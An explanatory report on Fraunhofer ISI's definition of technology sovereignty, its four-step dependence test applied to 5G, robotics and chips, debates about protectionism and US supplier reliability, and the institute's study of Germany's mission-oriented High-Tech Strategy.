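# Fraunhofer ISI on technology sovereignty and mission-oriented innovation policy for AI

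## What Fraunhofer ISI means by technology sovereignty

The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research ISI, founded in Karlsruhe in 1972, studies the conditions in which innovations arise and their effects on the economy and society. It is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large applied research organisation. Much of its advice to German and European policymakers is shaped by the ideas of technology sovereignty and mission-oriented innovation policy. Technology sovereignty is roughly a state's ability to make or reliably obtain the technologies it cannot do without. Mission-oriented innovation policy organises public research around stated goals for solving social problems. Both ideas are relevant to how Europe should deal with its dependence on the United States and China in AI.

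Fraunhofer ISI's *Facts and figures* lists about 390 staff, some 400 projects a year and a budget of 40.4 million euros in 2024, most of it from contracts with public bodies, industry and foundations. Fraunhofer ISI's *Annual Report 2025* names the German parliament, the European Patent Office and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre among its clients, so the institute earns part of its income from the public authorities it advises. Jakob Edler, a scholar of innovation policy who has also held a chair in Manchester, became managing director in October 2018, according to Falling Walls' speaker profile *Jakob Edler*. He remains executive director, alongside Marion Weissenberger-Eibl as institute director, and in February 2025 he discussed technology sovereignty with officials of the Federal Chancellery.

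### The definition of 2020

By the spring of 2020, European governments were arguing over whether Huawei, the Chinese market leader, should supply their 5G mobile networks, and trade conflicts had shaken the assumption that open markets would stay open. Then the pandemic left countries short of masks and medicines, and politicians began to ask what a country must be able to produce for itself. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, and industry associations had already put technology sovereignty back on the agenda. In *Technology sovereignty*, a position paper published that July, Edler, Blind and colleagues (2020) saw a growing conflict between the demand for such sovereignty and the export-based economic model that had served Germany well.

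Fraunhofer ISI defined technology sovereignty as the ability of a state or a federation of states to develop the technologies it considers critical to its welfare, competitiveness and capacity to act, or to source them from other economic areas "without one-sided structural dependency". Almost every part of this definition clarifies a point that was vague in the public debate.

Technology sovereignty belongs to a state or a federation, not a company. The state judges which technologies are critical, meaning indispensable now or in future. That judgement is political, though Edler and colleagues want analysis behind it. A state can be sovereign in a critical technology by producing it at home, by being able to start production in the short to medium term, or by buying it abroad, provided the dependence is not both one-sided and structural. A dependence is one-sided when the supplier needs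 nothing comparable in return. If the need is mutual, a supplier that cuts off deliveries puts its own supplies at risk. "Structural" excludes passing shortages, and Edler and colleagues have in mind a horizon of about six months to ten years. They place the shortages of face masks and toilet paper in 2020 outside the concept, since better stock-keeping would have dealt with them. Sovereignty in this sense is a matter of degree and can change over time.

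Edler and colleagues consider technology sovereignty "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for innovation sovereignty and economic sovereignty. Innovation sovereignty is the ability to turn technologies into innovations that people use, which also requires infrastructure, production capacity and suitable regulation. A country with excellent battery research but no battery factories has some technology sovereignty but little innovation sovereignty. Economic sovereignty is broader still. It is the ability to generate prosperity without depending unilaterally on outsiders, and it also requires access to capital and natural resources. Technology is likewise necessary but not sufficient for the state to perform its public duties. Edler and colleagues nonetheless give technology a special place among these requirements because competence renews itself, unlike a deposit of ore. A policy for technology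 sovereignty therefore supplements ordinary innovation policy but cannot replace it.

### Three functions, and why the EU is the unit

A technology can be critical because the state needs it for its core duties, because society needs it for things like health care and energy, or because the economy needs it to stay competitive. For each of these needs, Edler and colleagues distinguish between protecting what exists, withstanding crises and shaping new developments.

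| Aim | State duties | Society's needs | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect what exists | Defence, public security, administration | Water supply, transport links, health system | Jobs in mechanical and automotive engineering |
| Withstand crises | Military conflict, terror attacks | Pandemics, climate-related crises, terror attacks | Euro crisis, structural breaks |
| Shape new developments | Control over one's own information, geopolitical position (5G, an EU cloud) | Energy transition, sustainable mobility | Electric vehicles, networked factories |

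Fraunhofer ISI acknowledges that the boundaries between these functions are fluid, since a capability that is a commercial option today may become vital to hospitals or the police tomorrow. It keeps the functions separate for two reasons. First, a government that intervenes in markets owes the public a justification, and meeting the needs of hospitals is a different justification from helping exporters. Second, the function determines what could serve as a substitute. If the state needs secure communication, for instance, several technologies might provide it, so dependence on any one matters less.

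Fraunhofer ISI argues that Germany should seek technology sovereignty at the EU level. The single market has clear rules, and the EU holds many of the powers over foreign trade. Value chains are so intertwined across borders that one member state can hardly be separated from the rest, and the members share a democratic model of society. Fraunhofer ISI considers politically motivated disruption within the EU very unlikely because of these ties. In addition, no member state is large enough to match the United States or China. If Germany sought sovereignty for itself, it would also weaken its neighbours' trust in mutual obligations and so create the insecurity it wanted to guard against.

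The argument from size is hard to dispute, but the confidence in solidarity is less secure. In his 2024 chapter *Technology sovereignty of the EU*, Edler recalls that member states turned inward in the first weeks of the pandemic and medical goods crossed borders only to a limited extent, though governments soon reversed course. He also sees a problem of legitimacy, because favouring some technologies produces winners and losers among countries, and he expects voters to accept such choices more easily from a national government than from Brussels. A 2021 survey he cites, conducted in eight countries, found majorities for strengthening European sovereignty overall but divided publics in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Edler calls it a profound dilemma that technology strategies are only promising at the EU level, where the authority to make hard choices is weakest.

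### Between open markets and self-sufficiency

The position paper offered a definition with little theory behind it. *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2023, in *Research Policy*) supplied some. It defines sovereignty as a state's agency within the international system, meaning a government's freedom to act, rather than dominion of the kind a state has over its territory. A government can therefore be sovereign with respect to chips without a chip factory on its soil. This freedom is a means to the two established aims of innovation policy, which are to sustain national competitiveness and to build the capacity for large transformations such as the energy transition.

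The article then takes a position between naive globalism and near-autarky. Naive globalism largely neglects the risks of collaboration. It rests on the post-Cold War belief that a country could reach reliable and mutually beneficial agreements with any other, whatever its ideology. According to the article, events have shattered that belief. Advocates of near-autarky overlook that duplicating at home what others already make well is expensive, and that every severed tie gives the other side one less reason to cooperate.

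The emphasis shifted slightly as the work progressed. In the abstract of their 2021 discussion paper of the same title, Edler, Blind and colleagues name autarky and protectionism as the dangers and say future policy should find a "stable, albeit dynamic, equilibrium between sovereignty and openness". The remark about shattered assumptions appears only in the 2023 abstract, published after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

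### What sets it apart from competitiveness and autonomy

Much of the confusion about technology sovereignty comes from related concepts, which Edler's 2024 chapter distinguishes at length. The closest is technological competitiveness. From the late 2000s the European Commission pursued a policy for "key enabling technologies", those with uses across many industries, so that Europe could produce them and capture most of the value they add. Technology sovereignty has a wider purpose, since it includes the state's duties and society's needs as well as profit. It is also less demanding in one respect, because secure access to a technology can replace producing it.

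Suppose Europe does not make a critical technology, but several dependable countries do, and any of them could step in if another failed. Europe would be uncompetitive in that technology but sovereign by Edler's standard. He points out that small countries are routinely in this position. The conclusion depends on the suppliers being both several and dependable. If they all relied on the same upstream factory, having a choice among them would offer little protection.

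Europe would not be sovereign in a technology if it could not make one vital component and the supply from abroad were in danger, even if it led the world in that technology and had strong patent and export figures. An assessment must therefore follow each technology down to its raw materials, which earlier policy often neglected because it trusted that inputs would flow freely. The supply of such inputs can be highly concentrated. *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* (March and Schieferdecker, 2021) puts China's share of the world's rare earth supply above 90 percent.

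Edler adds a condition that the 2020 definition did not spell out. Even when Europe can import a technology without risk, it is not fully sovereign if the product's built-in features conflict with European values and norms. A surveillance function that nobody can switch off would be an example. The condition is reasonable, but it makes sovereignty harder to achieve through imports. Suppliers must be dependable and also build products that Europeans find acceptable, and the more demanding Europe's norms are, the fewer suppliers will qualify. Applied strictly, the condition could push a policy of secure access back towards domestic production.

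Open strategic autonomy is broader than technology sovereignty. It is the EU's aim of being able to act alone in strategically important fields, of which technology is only one, while cooperating wherever it can. Edler describes a possible virtuous circle in which open trade makes Europe richer, wealth gives it influence in negotiations over rules and standards, and that influence brings further gains from trade. Any restriction imposed for the sake of sovereignty interferes with this circle, and he thinks the resulting losses are hard to predict. He is also wary of policymakers adding further aims to the concept. The Commission's 2023 economic security strategy added risks such as leaked know-how and economic coercion, and with each added risk more technologies qualify as critical. He also thinks that if policymakers link sovereignty to regional cohesion, they are likely to fail on at least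 one of the two.

Digital sovereignty covers only digital technology, but more kinds of actors can hold it than can hold technology sovereignty. France and Germany agreed on a definition in June 2026, which the German digital ministry (BMDS) published with its announcement, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define it as the capability of the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies independently and securely. The test is whether the holder has the final say over its own processes. A town hall could therefore lack digital sovereignty because its software vendor can lock it in, even if Germany as a whole has ample access to software.

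### Rival definitions

Some definitions require more than access. Edler quotes a 2021 definition from the European Parliamentary Research Service, under which Europe should be able to develop, provide, protect and retain critical technologies, and to decide independently in a globalised world. Edler counts this among the broader approaches, in which a sovereign system must be able to produce the technology itself. The argument for this requirement is that producers earn the profits and steer the technology's further development, while buyers take what the market offers. By this standard, Europe in the first case would not be sovereign, because it has many dependable suppliers but no production of its own.

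March and Schieferdecker, who worked at Germany's research ministry but wrote in their own names, base technological sovereignty on competence. They begin with political sovereignty, which requires a legitimate and effective final authority at home and freedom from foreign control. They argue that new technologies disturb it by, among other things, shifting power to companies, creating new dependence on foreign suppliers and posing new threats to security. They define technological sovereignty as a society's ability to decide for itself how to shape the technologies that affect its political and economic sovereignty. The necessary competences run from identifying and assessing a technology to producing it, though they insist that being able to produce does not oblige anyone to produce everything. By their definition, Europe in the first case would need both dependable suppliers and people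 who understand the technology well enough to judge it and, if necessary, develop it further.

March and Schieferdecker object that the ISI definition has no connection to economic, political or legal concepts of sovereignty, and so leaves open who within a state develops and applies technologies. Later work by Edler and colleagues supplies the missing connection by describing sovereignty as governmental agency. March and Schieferdecker still say more about who develops and applies technologies, because they tie sovereignty to the skills of citizens and firms, and hence to education. They also explain that values matter early because norms enter a technology through its design, so a state that regulates only finished products acts too late.

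The Franco-German paper is the most operational of the group. It sets out six dimensions, including legal enforceability, data protection and the ease of switching providers. Strength in one can compensate for weakness in another, but the demands are stricter where the risk is higher. Imports can qualify, but the first criterion on its list is a provider whose top holding company has its headquarters in an EU member state, and companies from trusted partner countries qualify only "under certain risk-based conditions". A dependable foreign supplier is therefore closer to an exception here than it is for Edler, who considers it a normal route to sovereignty.

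### Protectionism and relabelling

Critics have long suspected that technology sovereignty is disguised protectionism. They draw on classic trade theory, in which countries gain by specializing in what they do relatively well and lose those gains by pursuing self-sufficiency. Edler and colleagues reply that their definition excludes autarky and preserves the international division of labour. That answers the objection to the concept, but not the worry about how governments and lobbyists will use it, which Edler takes seriously. He warns that once the state is responsible for securing production, companies may gain more from lobbying than from performing well in the market. World markets could split into blocs with incompatible standards. Governments also tend to pick the same technologies. Lee and colleagues compared the lists drawn up by eight countries and the EU and found them astonishingly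 similar, which points to intense competition over a few fields and less variety elsewhere. Edler wants any strategy to treat such side effects as criteria.

March and Schieferdecker argue that sovereignty and trade strengthen each other. Technological capability creates new exports, helps buyers judge the quality of imports, and lets firms that do their own research make better use of foreign knowledge. Trade in turn enlarges the market for new products and increases the incentive to innovate. The evidence they review is strong for the effect of capability on exports. For the reverse effect, early studies found only weak support and more recent ones found much more. This argument is a good defence of research and education, which few free traders oppose, but a weaker defence of rules that favour suppliers by the location of their headquarters, where there is most reason to suspect protectionism.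 The Franco-German paper rejects protectionism and promises to honour trade agreements, but keeping that promise will require care in applying its headquarters criterion.

Blankertz (2026) makes a different criticism in *Digitale Souveränität*, writing that the EU's digital plans copy Donald Trump's logic that might makes right and even deepen dependencies. She observes that Nvidia and Microsoft have turned the term into a sales strategy for more chips and data centres in Europe. She is criticising EU policy, not the institute's definition, but her observation fits Edler's fear that using a concept loosely encourages every interested party to claim it.

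The remaining objection is that the term merely relabels competitiveness. In *Vehicles of Sovereignty*, Thomas König calls the ISI definition probably the most sophisticated available but still wonders which problem the concept is meant to solve. Edler concedes that many studies of technology sovereignty measure competitiveness under a new name. He argues that a proper analysis has to establish three things that patent rankings don't show: why a technology is critical, whether trusted partners can supply it and its components, and whether it fits European values.

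At the end of the same chapter, however, he departs from this distinction and recommends understanding sovereignty as technological leadership, with Europe creating technologies that the rest of the world cannot do without. This has some logic, since a supplier that needs something from Europe will hesitate to cut it off. But if Europe must lead to be sovereign, a policy of sovereignty is close to the older policy of key enabling technologies. The distinction is clearest for technologies that serve the state's duties and society's needs, which may be critical even if they never earn Europe any money.

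## How the institute tests for dependence: 5G, chips and digital infrastructure

In the 2020 position paper, Edler and colleagues proposed a four-step test that governments can use to assess their position in a particular technology against Fraunhofer ISI's definition of technology sovereignty. They tried it on 5G mobile networks and industrial robots.

### The four steps

The institute first assesses whether a technology is critical, now or in future, and how far an outside shock could threaten access to it. It examines only critical technologies more closely.

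Analysts then identify which of the three functions makes the technology critical, because that determines what counts as a substitute. For instance, a country whose economy depends on selling robots cannot replace them with something else.

The third step is to define the political boundary within which the technology should be available. For Germany that is the EU, though Edler and colleagues would redraw the boundary if ties among its members weakened. The risk also varies among countries outside the EU. A trade agreement with a similar democracy, such as Canada or Japan, can reduce concern about a technology that Europe does not produce.

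Finally, analysts ask whether Europe has the necessary abilities itself or has secure access to those of others. Production at home counts in Europe's favour only if the components are secure too. Imports are riskier if suppliers are few or unreliable, and less risky if the supplier also needs something from Europe or if a substitute exists. The substitute has to pass the same test, so that Europe doesn't swap one dependence for another.

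All this applies to the definition's horizon of roughly six months to ten years. Over longer periods, a country can acquire new skills, but it can also become so committed to a supplier that switching is extremely expensive.

### What the indicators measure

The paper relies mainly on counts to assess a country's own abilities. A country's share of the world's patents in a field indicates its technical know-how, and its share of scientific publications indicates its research strength. Analysts can also compute specialisation, which compares a country's share in one field with its share in all fields. Contributions to international standards show who influences a technology's future development, while production and export figures show whether the country turns its knowledge into goods.

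Another set of indicators measures dependence on other countries. Trade balances for a single technology show how much a country imports and from where. Complexity indices help show where a technology sits in the production chain. The paper suggests judging a supplier country's reliability by its record of following World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and by the World Bank's governance indicators, which rate factors such as political stability and control of corruption. Expert surveys are meant to put the numbers in context.

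The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures supplier concentration by adding up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, while ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, which makes sense because they are the hardest to replace.

Edler and colleagues say that analysts must weigh all these results against one another, but they set no weights or thresholds. Two careful analysts could therefore use the same figures and disagree about whether Europe is sovereign.

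### 5G and the Huawei question

5G clearly passes the first two steps because the state, public services and almost every industry rely on mobile networks. The geographic boundary is Europe, where countries have acted together in this field since they agreed on the GSM mobile standard in the early 1990s.

The paper cites a 2020 patent analysis as evidence of Europe's own abilities. Chinese companies held 33 percent of 5G patents worldwide, South Korean companies 27 percent, European companies 17 percent and US companies 14 percent. Huawei was the largest single holder with 15 percent, followed by Samsung with 13 percent. Two of the leading makers of network equipment, Nokia and Ericsson, were European, and both had a larger share of patents in 5G than in 4G. Edler and colleagues concluded that there was in principle no one-sided dependence on China, and that a debate focused on Huawei was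 too narrow. They advised Europe to buy more from its own suppliers, explore purchases from South Korea and the United States, and build a European network of firms and researchers around Nokia and Ericsson.

The paper recommends the Herfindahl-Hirschman index but does not calculate it for 5G. Its patent shares allow a rough illustration, with each region treated as one supplier. The squares of the four shares are 1,089, 729, 289 and 196, which total 2,303. The remaining 9 percent adds almost nothing if it is spread among many countries and 81 if it belongs to one, so the index is between about 2,300 and 2,385. If Europe excludes China and the other shares are scaled up to total 100 percent, South Korea has about 40 percent, Europe 25 and the United States 21, and the index rises to between about 2,700 and 2,885. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly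 concentrated.

Excluding the supplier that worries Europe most makes the score worse, because the index measures how evenly the shares are spread, regardless of who holds them. Suppliers' reliability therefore has to be judged separately. The index also counts Europe's own share as concentration, although that share protects Europe.

Patent shares are a poor measure of supply. A patent shows that a company invented something, but not that it makes equipment, has spare capacity or is willing to sell. LG held 11 percent of 5G patents and Qualcomm 6, yet neither makes base stations, the radio units on masts and roofs. For these, dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) names Ericsson and Nokia as the main alternatives to the Chinese companies. Europe therefore has fewer suppliers to choose from than the patent figures suggest. Both are European, which helps sovereignty, but having so few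 suppliers is less favourable for prices.

Switching suppliers is slow even when alternatives are on the market. The paper reports that when Vodafone decided in early 2020 to remove Huawei from sensitive parts of its network, it expected extra costs of about 200 million euros and a possible delay of two to five years.

Governments have since gone further than the paper's conclusion might suggest. In July 2024 the German interior ministry agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core network by the end of 2026, and from critical functions in the systems that manage the rest of the network by the end of 2029. The agreement largely exempted base stations. According to dasTECHNO, which draws on reports in *Handelsblatt* and *Golem*, the German network regulator now plans to class all base station functions as critical, which would allow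 the ministry to ban Chinese equipment there too. The plan was still undecided in early November 2026, and all the network operators called it disproportionate.

The European Commission proposed in January 2026 that operators remove high-risk suppliers within 36 months. Member states want a more flexible deadline that takes account of the alternatives available (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. EU governments have reportedly dropped that idea for fear of Chinese retaliation, though regulators could still ban equipment from individual companies (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Huawei would remain exposed to restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait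 à classer la Chine* (2026).

The cost is disputed. In *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the operator Magenta cites an industry estimate of up to 40 billion euros for all of Europe. Both Xinhua and the operators have an interest in a high figure, but nobody disputes that replacing thousands of mobile sites takes years.

These events support the paper's point that Europe can consider removing Huawei only because Nokia and Ericsson exist. They also expose a gap in the test, which concentrates on whether a supplier might stop delivering. Officials mainly fear that Chinese equipment already in the network could be used for espionage or sabotage. Edler's later condition, that a technology's built-in features must fit European values, partly closes this gap.

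The paper also treats mutual dependence as a safeguard, but the fear of retaliation shows that this dependence makes Europe hesitate too. And the EU is less unified than the third step assumes. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) reports that Spain decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks while Germany was preparing to push it out, and describes the two as the EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers.

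### Robots, and the chips inside them

Europe started from a much stronger position in robotics. Nine member states, including Germany and Italy, were net exporters of robots, and Germany had the third-highest density of industrial robots in the world in 2018. But its home market was only about a sixth the size of China's, so European makers depended on selling abroad. Closing markets to protect them would have destroyed much of their industry.

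Edler and colleagues found the weakness further up the supply chain, where only two relevant microchip production sites were left in Europe and many basic components were imported, mainly from Asia. They saw no dependence yet on any single country or company, but warned that one could arise as electronics and software came to account for more of a robot's value. They also worried that foreign buyers would acquire European firms for their know-how. They advised strengthening existing skills, guarding against such takeovers and buying from several suppliers where building up production in Europe made no sense.

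Export figures alone would have put Europe among the leaders and hidden this weakness. Oddly, the paper's 5G case does not extend as far up the supply chain. It does not cover who makes the advanced chips that Nokia and Ericsson equipment also needs.

Later studies have confirmed the weakness in chips. In a 2022 study of key technologies for the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which reports to the German government, Henning Kroll, a co-author of the 2020 paper, and colleagues found the EU weak in digital technologies, including microelectronics. Di Girolamo and colleagues measured how hard a country's technologies are for others to copy in a 2023 working paper for the European Commission, which Edler discusses in his 2024 chapter. They found that Europe had lost ground to other large economies over thirty years and was weak in semiconductors and computer technology,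 though fairly strong in technologies for the green transition. But the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the world's leading chip factories also depend on Europe.

The EU's main response is the Chips Act, in force since September 2023. It funds research, allows member states to subsidise factories, and aims to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet that goal, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent. Three months later Intel gave up its planned factory in Magdeburg, the largest project in Germany.

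By the institute's own test, Europe should aim to ensure that hospitals, carmakers and robot makers would still get the chips they need in a crisis, rather than aim for a market share. It could win twenty percent of the market with chips that it can easily buy elsewhere. Cars and machines mostly use older types of chip, and the factory that the Taiwanese company TSMC began building in Dresden in 2024 with three European partners is designed to make them. The factory may do more for sovereignty than its small share of world output suggests.

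A shortage of even simple chips can disrupt industry. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers warned that production might stop. Nexperia made many of the chips in Europe but sent them to China for packaging, a dependence that would not have shown up in a patent count or a list of factories.

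### Open source, standards and Gaia-X

A country can sometimes avoid dependence in software without producing any itself. Anyone may use, change and pass on open-source software, so a supplier cannot simply withdraw it. Knut Blind, an economist at the institute and co-author of the 2020 paper, led a study of the economic effects of open-source software for the European Commission in 2021. The researchers used a survey, case studies and a statistical analysis of how economic output in EU countries varied with their contributions to open-source projects. They measured these contributions largely on the platform GitHub.

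They estimated that companies in the EU invested about 1 billion euros in open source in 2018 and that open source added between 65 and 95 billion euros to the EU economy. They also estimated that 10 percent more contributions would raise GDP by 0.4 to 0.6 percent. A positive effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain, because countries with many good programmers are likely both to contribute more code and to grow faster, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the contributions statistically. The gain in sovereignty is also partial. Anyone can use the code for free, but someone has to maintain it, and Microsoft owns GitHub.

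Open standards work in a similar way, because a buyer can replace one supplier with another when both build to the same specification. Edler and colleagues cite the car industry, where standards increase competition among suppliers. They also recommend patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together so that no single owner can block the technology. Europe gains most if its engineers help to write the standard, because they can steer it towards technologies that European firms already have. But other countries can send engineers too, and a standard keeps markets open only as long as the large powers all follow it.

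Gaia-X was the best-known attempt to apply this thinking to data infrastructure. Germany and France launched it in 2019 and 2020, and the position paper presented it as a framework in which European services could operate without relying directly on outside providers. It became a Brussels association that writes common rules, labels and technical specifications for exchanging data, rather than the European rival to the large American clouds that many politicians had expected. The association let Amazon, Microsoft and Google join, and the French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at the influence of such members. Some industries use the specifications, notably carmakers in the Catena-X data network. But these rules do not create computing capacity, and in 2025 the market research firm Synergy estimated that European companies held only about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market.

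### What the instruments cost

The 2021 version of *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy* sorts its recommendations into three groups. The first is better intelligence and foresight, which governments need to see where they should act. The second consists of familiar research policy tools, such as funding, training and public demand. The third aims specifically at sovereignty and includes standards, competition policy, investment controls and stronger international institutions. The 2020 paper does not estimate what the instruments it recommends would cost.

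| Instrument | Purpose | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring technologies and supply chains | Find dangerous dependencies before a crisis | Permanent staff, and data that companies prefer to keep secret |
| Research funding and university posts | Keep enough people who understand the technology | Results take years, and no country can cover every field |
| Research with foreign partners | Gain access and make the need mutual | Partners learn as well and may become competitors |
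| Open standards, patent pools, open source | Prevent control by one company | Rivals benefit too, and patent owners may earn less |
| Public procurement | Give European producers a first customer | Public bodies may pay more or get less mature products |
| Control of foreign takeovers | Keep know-how in Europe | Founders have fewer buyers and may find less capital |
| Stronger WTO rules | Keep foreign supplies reliable | The EU must obey them too, which limits favours to its own firms |

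The 2020 list omits production subsidies, although governments now rely heavily on them. The German discussion paper *Focus on technological sovereignty* (2025) reports that subsidies, excluding export subsidies, have made up about half of state interventions in rich economies since 2023. The institute prefers to support knowledge and open markets, which is cheaper than subsidizing production and less likely to provoke other countries, but slower. Research alone does not bring a factory to Europe when other governments offer to subsidize it.

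Edler's advice on EU strategy is mostly about coordination. He wants the EU to monitor technologies and raw materials systematically, align research policy with trade, industrial and foreign policy, and form explicit partnerships with trusted countries. The single market should be Europe's greatest asset, but differing national rules still make it harder for digital companies to grow there than in the United States or China. Time is short because he expects the EU's share of the world economy to fall from 15 percent in 2022 to 9 percent by 2050, and its influence over global rules to shrink with it. In *Framework Programme 10 must recognise that autonomy depends on international cooperation*, Edler applies the argument to the EU research programme that begins in 2028. He warns that restricting scientific cooperation would make research less productive for everyone, so he wants the programme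 to use openness to gain autonomy.

### Measuring competitiveness by mistake

Edler argues that many studies of technology sovereignty measure competitiveness instead, because they use data on scientific strength, technological leadership and trade patterns. He thinks researchers also confuse whether a technology is indispensable with how good Europe is at it.

The complaint applies in part to his own institute's 2020 paper. Its 5G case opens with patent shares and bases its first conclusion about dependence on them and on the presence of two strong European firms. But it also examines foreign suppliers and substitutes, which a pure study of competitiveness would not do. The choice of indicators matters. Da Ponte and colleagues later built a sovereignty index for 5G that also covers skilled workers, logistics and raw materials, and Europe scored far below both China and the United States.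 This result is much more pessimistic than the institute's, but the two are hard to compare because the index ranks Europe against rivals, whereas the institute asked whether Europe could get what it needed.

More recent work at the institute comes closer to the concept. In a 2023 study of the pharmaceutical sector, Reiss and colleagues examined both how strong a country is in a technology and how closely it is linked to others through joint publications, joint patents and trade. Strong countries with close links benefit from mutual dependence. In a weak country, the same links signal vulnerability, while a strong but isolated country risks missing what others invent. Kroll and colleagues distinguished reliance on foreign knowledge from reliance on foreign goods and also considered the risk attached to each trading partner. They would call for a sovereignty policy only where an industry relies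 heavily on a technology, Europe depends on outsiders for it, and the supply cannot be trusted.

### Is the United States a safe supplier?

Any such measure depends on how it rates supplier countries, and the 2020 paper is now outdated in this respect. In the 5G case, it counted US companies as a way to reduce supply risk, citing the United States' higher governance ranking than China and South Korea. It also mentions a trade agreement, but that was with South Korea, and the EU had no comparable agreement with the United States.

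The paper described the United States as increasingly protectionist in its introduction and listed trade conflicts and breaches of WTO rules among its indicators, but it did not apply these two indicators to the United States in the 5G case. By 2020 Washington had already imposed tariffs on European steel and paralysed the WTO's appeals body by blocking new judges, so applying the institute's own indicators would have produced a warning. Edler was more cautious in 2024, when he wrote that a more protectionist administration could make existing dependencies more dangerous.

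That administration took office in January 2025. It announced broad tariffs on European goods in April and agreed in July to cap most of them at 15 percent. In January 2026 President Trump threatened several European countries with further tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. These actions show that the administration is ready to use economic ties as leverage against allies, though tariffs on European exports do not cut off Europe's supplies. The outgoing Biden administration had given a more direct warning in January 2025, when it issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips some EU member states could buy. The new administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect.

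Governance scores could not have predicted this because they measure how well a country is run at home, and a well-run state with effective export controls is better able to restrict supplies than a chaotic one. A better indicator would measure how often a government has used trade, technology or payments to put pressure on its partners, and how much Europe could withhold in return. By that measure, the United States would still look safer than China in most technologies, but no longer safe enough to be Europe's only supplier.

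## Mission-oriented innovation policy and its trial in Germany

A government that has secured access to a technology still has to decide what to use it for. In mission-oriented innovation policy, the state first sets a goal for solving a social problem, then directs research, regulation, public purchasing and other instruments towards it. *Lessons for Future Mission-oriented Innovation Policies* (Roth, Lindner and colleagues, 2021) uses Fraunhofer ISI's definition, which requires the goal to be ambitious, measurable and tied to a date, and the work to cut across sectors and policy fields.

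A funding programme for a technology has a more modest purpose than a mission. A grant programme for battery research succeeds when good projects receive the money and produce results. A mission to cut traffic emissions succeeds only if emissions fall, whether because of better batteries, more trains or fewer journeys. Governments also ran missions in the 1950s and 1960s, but those had technical goals, and engineers could tell when they had reached them. The newer missions deal with problems like climate change and ageing, where people disagree about the solution and sometimes about what the problem is.

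### Accelerators and transformers

Germany's first High-Tech Strategy, in 2006, supported 17 fields of technology. The High-Tech Strategy 2025, adopted in 2018, introduced twelve missions. These varied so much that Fraunhofer ISI needed a way to sort them. *Developing a Typology for Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Wittmann, Hufnagl et al., 2020) distinguishes missions by how much change they require.

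An accelerator mission speeds up a scientific or technical solution. One example is Germany's mission to build up battery cell production, where the product is known and the state has to fund research and create conditions in which companies will manufacture it. A transformer mission must also change behaviour and institutions. The mission on safe, networked and clean mobility is an example, because better engines alone won't achieve it. People have to travel differently, several ministries have to act together, and some industries may lose business to others. Wittmann and colleagues divide each group again by whether the mission starts from a problem or a solution.

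| Type | Starting point | What has to change | German example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 1 | A problem without a known solution | Scientific knowledge | Combating cancer |
| Accelerator 2 | A technology already chosen | Rules, infrastructure and uptake | Battery cell production |
| Transformer 1 | A solution broadly agreed | Production systems | Circular economy |
| Transformer 2 | A problem without an agreed solution | Behaviour, institutions and the distribution of costs | Clean mobility |

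Seven of the twelve missions were transformers, so most of the strategy called for changes that a research ministry cannot bring about with grants. The classification rests on the judgement of team members, who read the official documents and scored each mission on criteria such as the number of ministries and social groups it involved. A statistical cluster analysis reproduced the four types, but it used the team's own scores, so it mainly shows that the scoring was consistent. A mission's wording also affected its classification. The mission on industrial carbon emissions counts as an accelerator because its description concentrated on new technology, and Wittmann and colleagues concede that another reading was possible.

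### What the institute found in the ministries

The institute's study of the strategy ran from April 2019 to December 2021. The research ministry commissioned and paid for it, and also led all twelve missions, some of them jointly with another ministry. The president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the institute's parent organisation, co-chaired the strategy's main advisory body, according to the High-Tech Forum's *Recommendations for further developing* (2021). Roth and colleagues say they worked independently, and their report is critical enough of the ministry to make that credible. But they asked only how to run missions better, not whether ordinary research funding would have done as well.

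They examined one mission of each type: combating cancer, making industry largely greenhouse gas neutral, creating a circular economy, and ensuring good living and working conditions throughout the country. They interviewed experts, analysed official documents and held workshops with policymakers and researchers, including some from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. They also had to reconstruct which policy instruments belonged to each mission, because the official lists were incomplete and contradicted one another.

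The goals were mostly ambitious, and few people would dispute that they were worthwhile. But some used undefined terms, such as "a good quality of life" or "avoidable cases of cancer", and most missions had no interim targets. That matters because a mission usually outlasts the government that starts it. The circular economy mission had a better defined goal, which was to raise resource productivity by 30 percent by 2030.

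Coordination between ministries was weak. German ministers run their departments with much autonomy, and ministries compete. Roth and colleagues found mostly what political scientists call negative coordination, in which ministries check that their plans don't collide and then work separately. Some missions had a working group of two or three ministries, which met with varying regularity, and others had none. Ministries and outside partners cooperated more closely in the cancer mission, which had its own project unit in the research ministry and thematic working groups.

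Most of the instruments were grants. The cancer mission used only instruments introduced after 2018, while the other three drew on existing programmes, often without adjusting them to the new goal. Roth and colleagues also calculated an index that rises when a government uses different instruments for different goals instead of repeating the same one. All four missions scored high, which is hard to reconcile with the other findings and suggests that the index is a poor measure of whether instruments work together.

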